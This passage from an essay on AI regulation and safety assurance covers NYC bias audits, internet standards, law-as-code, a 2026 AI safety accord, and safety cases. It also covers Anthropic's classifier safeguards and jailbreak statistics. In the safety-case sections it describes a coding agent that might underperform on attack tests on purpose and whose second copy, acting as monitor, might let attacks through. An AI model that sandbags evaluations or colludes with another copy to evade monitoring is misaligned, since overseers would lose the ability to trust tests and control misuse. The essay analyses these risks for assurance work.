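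| Companies expected to need about 12 months for a single standard, but would have only 6 to 8 months for all of them | Infeasibility |
| Legal technology companies reported annual compliance costs of €200,000 to €300,000 | Infeasibility for some small companies |
| A legal technology start-up struggled to reconcile professional secrecy with the duty to keep logs | Possible conflict |

The last complaint comes closest to a contradiction. Suppose a law firm's AI tool must log the documents it used, while national law forbids the tool's provider to store anything about the client. The provider might comply with both requirements by logging only the time and type of each event, or by leaving the logs with the law firm. The requirements conflict only if the Act demands details that the secrecy law forbids anyone suitable to keep. Kilian and colleagues report that secrecy rules differ between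 countries, but they don't identify two provisions that no log could satisfy together.

The interviewees had a commercial interest in lighter rules, and Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. The cost estimates therefore deserve some caution, although companies have little to gain by pretending not to know how to validate their products.

### New York's bias audit

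New York City required a bias test before the EU did. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to help select people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The main calculation is an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool recommends 60 of 200 white applicants and 42 of 200 Black applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer therefore complies by publishing its ratio, whether it is 0.7 or 0.2, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

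Auditors have some choice even in this simple calculation. Suppose there are also four Native American applicants and the tool recommends two. Their selection rate of 50% is now the highest, so the ratio for Black applicants falls from 0.7 to 0.42. The city's rules allow an auditor to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but don't require it. Two auditors could therefore both follow the rules and report different ratios from the same records.

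Auditors have had to make larger decisions too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process around it, and that they largely leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), one team of auditors turned the law into criteria for the impact calculation, governance and risk assessment, although the law's explicit minimum covers only the first. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino turned the audit into software and, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), report problems with the choice of metrics, the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data.

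In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The study also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies thought theirs was exempt. Under the city's final rules, for example, the law generally covers a tool only if its score outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight can argue that the law doesn't apply.

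Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly small total of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It requires an audit only if an employer uses a covered tool, so an employer without one complies automatically. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and an outsider who finds no report can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Employers also have a reason to decide that their tools aren't covered, since a poor ratio is embarrassing and might help someone sue. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, possibly because employers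 with worse results didn't publish them.

The auditors who applied Local Law 144 found gaps and ambiguities in it, but no contradiction. They could fill some of the gaps themselves, but only the city could make the law cover an employer that had decided it was exempt.

### Two implementations of an internet standard

Internet engineers have tried to keep the people who find defects close to those who can fix them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data. Its 1996 rulebook, RFC 2026, had three levels of standard. To reach the middle level, a specification needed at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, that worked together. Every option and feature had to meet this test, and the writers had to remove any that failed.

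Suppose a specification says that each message begins with its length. One team counts the length in bytes and another in characters. The two programs work together on plain English text, but fail on the first message with an accented letter that takes two bytes. Either team alone might have tested its program for months without noticing the ambiguity. A contradiction would stop both teams, because no program could satisfy the specification.

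The test is much less likely to find conflicts that arise only in rare circumstances, because the engineers must think to create them. Two teams may also misread the specification in the same way, or settle a difference by email and forget to correct the text. Still, programmers who find a problem can usually report it directly to the working group that wrote the specification, and they often belong to that group.

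Following the rule took a lot of time, and most specifications never moved beyond the lowest level, which normally required no implementation. People still built much of the internet on these specifications. In 2011 the IETF relaxed the process. RFC 6410 merged the two upper levels and dropped the formal interoperability report, on the grounds that widespread use was sufficient evidence. A full standard still needs two independent, interoperating implementations. But once a specification is in widespread use, correcting it may mean changing millions of machines.

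JTC 21 could use the same idea without the paperwork by asking two companies to each write an oversight procedure for the same trading system from the same draft standard. Each company's assessor would then inspect the other company's procedure. If either procedure failed, the committee would know which sentence of the draft to examine before anyone had to comply with it.

### Statutes as programs

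Some governments and researchers have gone further and translated statutes into software. In New Zealand's Better Rules trial of 2018, policy officials, legal drafters, rules analysts and programmers spent three weeks working together on parts of two existing laws, the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act. They concluded that a law is hard to turn into code if it was not written with that in mind, and recommended that such teams develop policy, legal text and code together. Anyone who noticed a defect could then raise it directly with the person able to amend the draft.

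*Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for existing statutes. Laws often state a general rule and scatter the exceptions over many pages, and Catala lets a programmer write them the same way, next to the legal text. When the program handles a case, it first looks for exceptions that apply, and uses the general rule if there are none. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops and reports a conflict. If neither the general rule nor any exception applies, it reports that it has no answer, which usually indicates a gap. These checks cover only the case being run, so someone still has to supply a witness situation.

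Catala's developers used it to program part of the rules on French family benefits, and found a bug in the government's software. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statutory Ambiguities* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) later found ambiguities in the law itself. It analysed a Catala version of the French housing benefit rules and identified several places where the result of a date calculation was unclear. For example, one month after 31 January could be 28 February or 1 March. Someone whose entitlement begins "one month after" that date might gain or lose a day, and a programmer who uses a standard software library will get one of the answers without having chosen it.

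The usual objection to law as code is that programs need definite answers where legislators left room for judgement, sometimes deliberately. New Zealand's Holidays Act gives employees four weeks of annual leave, but for someone with irregular shifts, the length of a "week" depends on what genuinely counts as that person's working week. Payroll software needs a number of hours or days. If the programmer uses the average over the past year, the software will apply that average as if it were the law, even to an employee whose hours doubled last month.

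Australia's Robodebt scheme did this on a large scale. Welfare entitlements depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the government often had only annual figures, so it spread the income evenly over the year. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and might receive a bill for benefits properly claimed while out of work. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The code had replaced a clear legal test with a convenient average, and many people received demands for money before anyone stopped it.

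The objection is strongest against code that quietly replaces the statute, and weaker against code that lawyers and programmers write as a check and then show to the legislators. *Catala* reports that working in the language led to rich discussions between lawyers and programmers and a better understanding of what the legislators meant. If the team has to choose the length of a week for the code, it can mark the choice and leave the legal text as it was.

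### Six companies and one deadline

A new exercise of this kind is under way in the United States, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, unlike California's Senate Bill 53 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

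The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the White House announced in December:

| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce which technical safety controls it plans, and when they will be ready | December 2026 |
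| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | January 2027 |

A company can meet all five, so the timetable isn't contradictory, but its order is awkward. Each company must hire an auditor up to a month before it has the standards the auditor will presumably use. The board committee may then review compliance with standards that took effect the same day. An auditor hired early could help by reading the drafts and asking what evidence would count as a failure, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

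The drafters will have to decide which models the controls cover, whether models in internal use count, what "minimum" means, and who may approve an exception. Unlike a New York auditor or a European assessor, they work for the organisation that can change the text, so a contradiction they find could be fixed within weeks, but they could also easily resolve it without telling anyone.

If the six companies write their standards separately, comparing them would help to show what the accord left open. But outsiders may never be able to compare them, because the companies have promised to announce their plans for the controls but have not promised to publish the standards.

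## Safety cases

The leaked-key company could test its two rules separately and pass both tests. In the test of R2, the 10-second rule, a script approves every request instantly. In the test of R1, the approval rule, a person looks at each request and nobody times it. A safety case makes the conflict between the rules easier to notice, because its author has to combine all the tests into one argument that the agent is safe enough for a stated use. The author would have to assume that approval takes less than a second when arguing about leaks, and that a reviewer spends four minutes studying each case when arguing about permanent damage. Anyone who reads the two assumptions together can see that they contradict each other.

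In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its safety requirements, from requirements validation, which checks whether those requirements deal with every hazard. Most test plans do verification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failed verification has caused no accidents of modern aircraft, even though engineers rely mainly on code reviews, automated code checks and testing. They trace the failures to requirements validation. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for instance, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A system can pass every test in the plan and still have this kind of defect.

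### Claims, evidence and doubts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, its users and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports the smallest claims. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

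Evidence rarely proves a claim, so a careful author also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would overturn a step in the argument if true. Suppose an agent fails a set of hacking exercises. This supports the claim that it can't hack, unless it failed on purpose or the testers gave it poor tools. The author can answer each defeater with more evidence or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

### Too weak to attack, good enough to guard

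Suppose the company wants to sell its coding agent to the public, and has to argue that customers won't get serious help with cyberattacks from it. The author writes two branches:

| | Inability | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is too weak to help with a serious attack | If a customer tries one anyway, a second copy of the agent will notice and end the session |
| Evidence | It solved 1 of 40 attack exercises | It flagged 96 of 100 planted attacks |
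| Assumption | The agent doesn't understand serious attacks | The agent understands serious attacks well enough to recognise them |
| Defeater | It did badly on purpose | The planted attacks were easier than real ones |

Both tests went well, but the two assumptions contradict each other. The author may simply have worded them too strongly, since recognising an attack may take less skill than carrying one out. A bank clerk can spot a forged note without being able to print one. Let c be the agent's skill at cyberattacks, h the skill needed to give serious help, and m the skill needed to monitor. The two branches then require:

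c < h and c ≥ m

Both can hold only if m is less than h. If h is 60, an agent with a skill of 50 is suitable when m is 40, but no agent is suitable when m is 70. Neither test measured m or h, so the company has to determine them before it can rely on both branches. It also has to consider skilled customers who use the agent for only part of an attack, because the monitor would then have to recognise work beyond the agent's own ability, which raises m.

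Even if m turns out to be higher than h, the flaw is in the argument, not the requirement, because the company could use a more capable model as the monitor without giving customers access to it. An engineer who reported that the safety requirement contradicted itself would be mistaking a problem with one author's way of meeting the requirement for a problem with the requirement itself.

The tests may also have used different settings. Perhaps the agent had web search while monitoring but not during the attack exercises. The scope has to specify which tools customers' agents will have. If customers can connect a search tool, the testers need to repeat the exercises with one. If the agent then solves 14 of the 40 exercises, it no longer looks too weak.

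Buhl and colleagues' own sketch combines similar elements. Its main argument is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and its scope includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. They don't say that the assistant is the same model, so the sketch doesn't contradict itself. They offer it only as an illustration, but anyone turning it into a real safety case would have to say which model the assistant is, and would then face the question about m and h.

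### What the sketches leave out

Most published safety cases for advanced AI are sketches, and safety engineers have found many gaps in them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one that claims a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and puts evidence directly beneath the claim, with no argument to connect them. An author would state the assumptions in that connecting argument. Without it, two branches of a safety case can rely on incompatible assumptions and still appear consistent.

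Feakins and colleagues also object that most sketches cover only the decision to release a model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. Finding contradictions early matters too, because a team that discovers during development that its agent can't monitor itself has time to train another monitor. If the team discovers this a week before release, it will be tempted to reword the assumption instead, which would be a silent resolution.

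Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps in engineering critical systems. They consider three the most important and the most prone to failure: hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall safety case. Even "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research proposal they single out as more rigorous than the companies' frameworks, doesn't explicitly cover any of the three.

Hazard analysis has to continue while the design changes, because a safeguard can introduce new hazards. If engineers add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay, they must ask what happens when that system fails. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training an AI model on human feedback, which makes it less likely to give dangerous answers but may make it more sycophantic. If a safety case has one branch about weapons and another about honesty, its writer could count this training as a safeguard in the first and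 never mention it in the second.

General-purpose models add a further difficulty, because their developers don't know how customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the customers who build applications have to do much of the safety work. The developer might assume that nobody will connect the agent to a search tool, while a customer assumes that the developer has tested it with one. Neither has written the whole argument, so neither will see that these assumptions conflict.

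### Anthropic's safeguards report

By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer argue that its newest model was too weak to help with biological weapons, so it had to argue that its safeguards were good enough. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of that argument. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

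Anthropic's policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic concedes that this has several reasonable interpretations, and that it couldn't set a numerical target because nobody can yet quantify the risk. It settled on putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It rejected stricter readings, such as a duty to guard against every route, partly because the burden would be disproportionate to the benefits. Writing the argument therefore exposed an ambiguity in the policy, which Anthropic resolved in its own favour, though it did so publicly.

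Anthropic also acknowledges the limits of its evidence. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got through all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work. The challenge tested earlier classifiers. Anthropic warns that the ones in the product may be easier to get past, because they are smaller and have to block fewer harmless requests by mistake. In an automated comparison, a newer version blocked 98.3% of a set of known attacks and an older one blocked 93.1%. The main analysis provisionally leaves out threats that need only brief help from a model, and Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely these threats are.

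Because the argument is in one document, readers can check whether its parts fit together. Anthropic expects that a highly effective universal jailbreak will be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Elsewhere it says that a quick fix often takes between one and ten days. If each fix takes d days and a new public jailbreak appears every T days, one is available for this share of the time:

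d/T

If each jailbreak takes three days to fix, "one day in ten" allows a new one only about once a month, or about once every 100 days if each fix takes ten days. The two statements are compatible only if such jailbreaks are rare, and Anthropic gives no measured rate for them.

Anthropic's data contradict its claim that a model without safeguards scored "consistently much higher" than answers obtained through jailbreaks. On the second of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 and the unguarded model's answers averaged 4.4. Anthropic made this comparison to show that jailbreaks weaken a model, but it acknowledges a likely defeater, that people stopped improving an answer as soon as it passed.

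Better support comes from a separate trial in which novices planned how to obtain a virus. The eight who used a jailbreak had an extra day but did no better than the eight who had only the internet. The eight who used a model without safeguards did significantly better than both groups. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak weakens a model this much.

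The policy required a compelling case that Anthropic had sufficiently mapped the threats, but the matching entry in the public version states only that the details are internal. Outsiders therefore can't check, for example, whether the branches about stolen model weights and about jailbreaks assume the same kind of attacker.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the document, found writing it useful. Collecting information from across the company made it much clearer where the biggest weaknesses were and which claims mattered most. The exercise also affected later decisions. When somebody proposed loosening a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is a rare first-hand account of what the exercise does for an AI company, but it is one participant's impression, and he describes finding weaknesses, not contradictions.

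### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have identified the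 fire risk and prevented the loss.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or mitigated, and that officials signed the document off during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon. Those open risks contradicted the claim that the aircraft was safe because its risks were under control. The contradiction was there on paper, but the people who approved the document either didn't notice it or didn't let it change the conclusion. The argument for drafting as a way to find contradictions depends on an honest attempt, and people who already believe the answer are unlikely to make one.

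The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base were best placed to object to the aircraft's safety case, but none of them helped to write it and very few knew that it existed. Similar complaints had come up years earlier in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

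### Arguing towards a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the fault is in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence as support, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Supporters of the method also take this objection seriously. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research finding that a safety case free of the bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce.

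The bias can hide contradictions. An author who wants both branches of the coding agent's safety case to succeed will readily believe that m is less than h, and has no reason to measure either number unless somebody else asks.

Leveson (2014) prefers to require a specific process. In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that people who follow a required process don't choose what to show the regulator, so confirmation bias doesn't arise. This is true of the choice of documents, but somebody still has to interpret the process. New York's auditors, for example, could follow the city's rules and report quite different ratios from the same records. A fixed process is also hard to write for a technology that changes every few months, which is one of Buhl and colleagues' main reasons for favouring safety cases.

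Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she doesn't substantiate this. Even if she did, the comparison would prove little, because drilling at sea is dangerous whether or not regulators require safety cases.

Neither side has much evidence. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), written by researchers in the field, calls the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". It found detailed anecdotes, literature reviews and interviews with practitioners, most of whom like the method, but no controlled comparison. Companies rarely share their safety cases, and no manager will pay for a second one just to see if it is better.

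Researchers could afford a smaller experiment. They could plant incompatible assumptions in the documents for an invented system, much as defects were planted in the cash machine requirements. Half the engineers would write a safety case and the other half a test plan, and the researchers would count how many in each group noticed the incompatibility. Until somebody does this, the claim that safety cases expose contradictions rests on reasoning about how safety cases work and on accounts such as Karnofsky's.

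### Challenge, and a different kind of report

An independent reviewer is the usual remedy for bias, but adds little if they share the belief that the aircraft is "safe anyway". The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. A reviewer is more useful if their job is to find defeaters and other people can read the result. Anthropic asked an internal team and METR to review its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assesses the danger that its Claude Opus 4 model might act against its developers' wishes, and published both reviews alongside the report.

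Written defeaters also let a reviewer see which doubts the author considered and ask about the others. They are especially useful for finding a doubt that affects two branches at once. If the coding agent hid its skill during the attack exercises, its second copy might also choose to let attacks through. The inability branch and the monitoring branch would then fail together, although each appears to back up the other.

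Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, but recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

Anthropic has gone further in this direction. The 2025 pilot report estimated a level of risk, and the company's policy, revised in February 2026, now requires it to publish such reports regularly. It doesn't have to show in them that a model meets a standard. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, since a high estimate no longer forces the company to pause.

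The change removes one source of bias, but it also removes a useful obstacle. The author of a safety case who finds two incompatible branches can't reach the conclusion, and has to stop or change something. The author of a risk report can always write down a number. Suppose the company estimates a 10% chance that its coding agent is strong enough to help with a serious attack despite its poor test results, and a 4% chance that the monitor misses any given attempt. If the two are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is:

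0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%

Now suppose that in half of the cases where the agent is strong enough, it hid its skill on purpose, and that its second copy would then let every attack through:

0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 5.2%

The second figure is 13 times the first, and the author would reach it only by asking whether both branches could fail for the same reason. A risk report therefore needs an argument that connects its parts, as a safety case does. It also needs a reader who is free to disagree with the number, as METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report.
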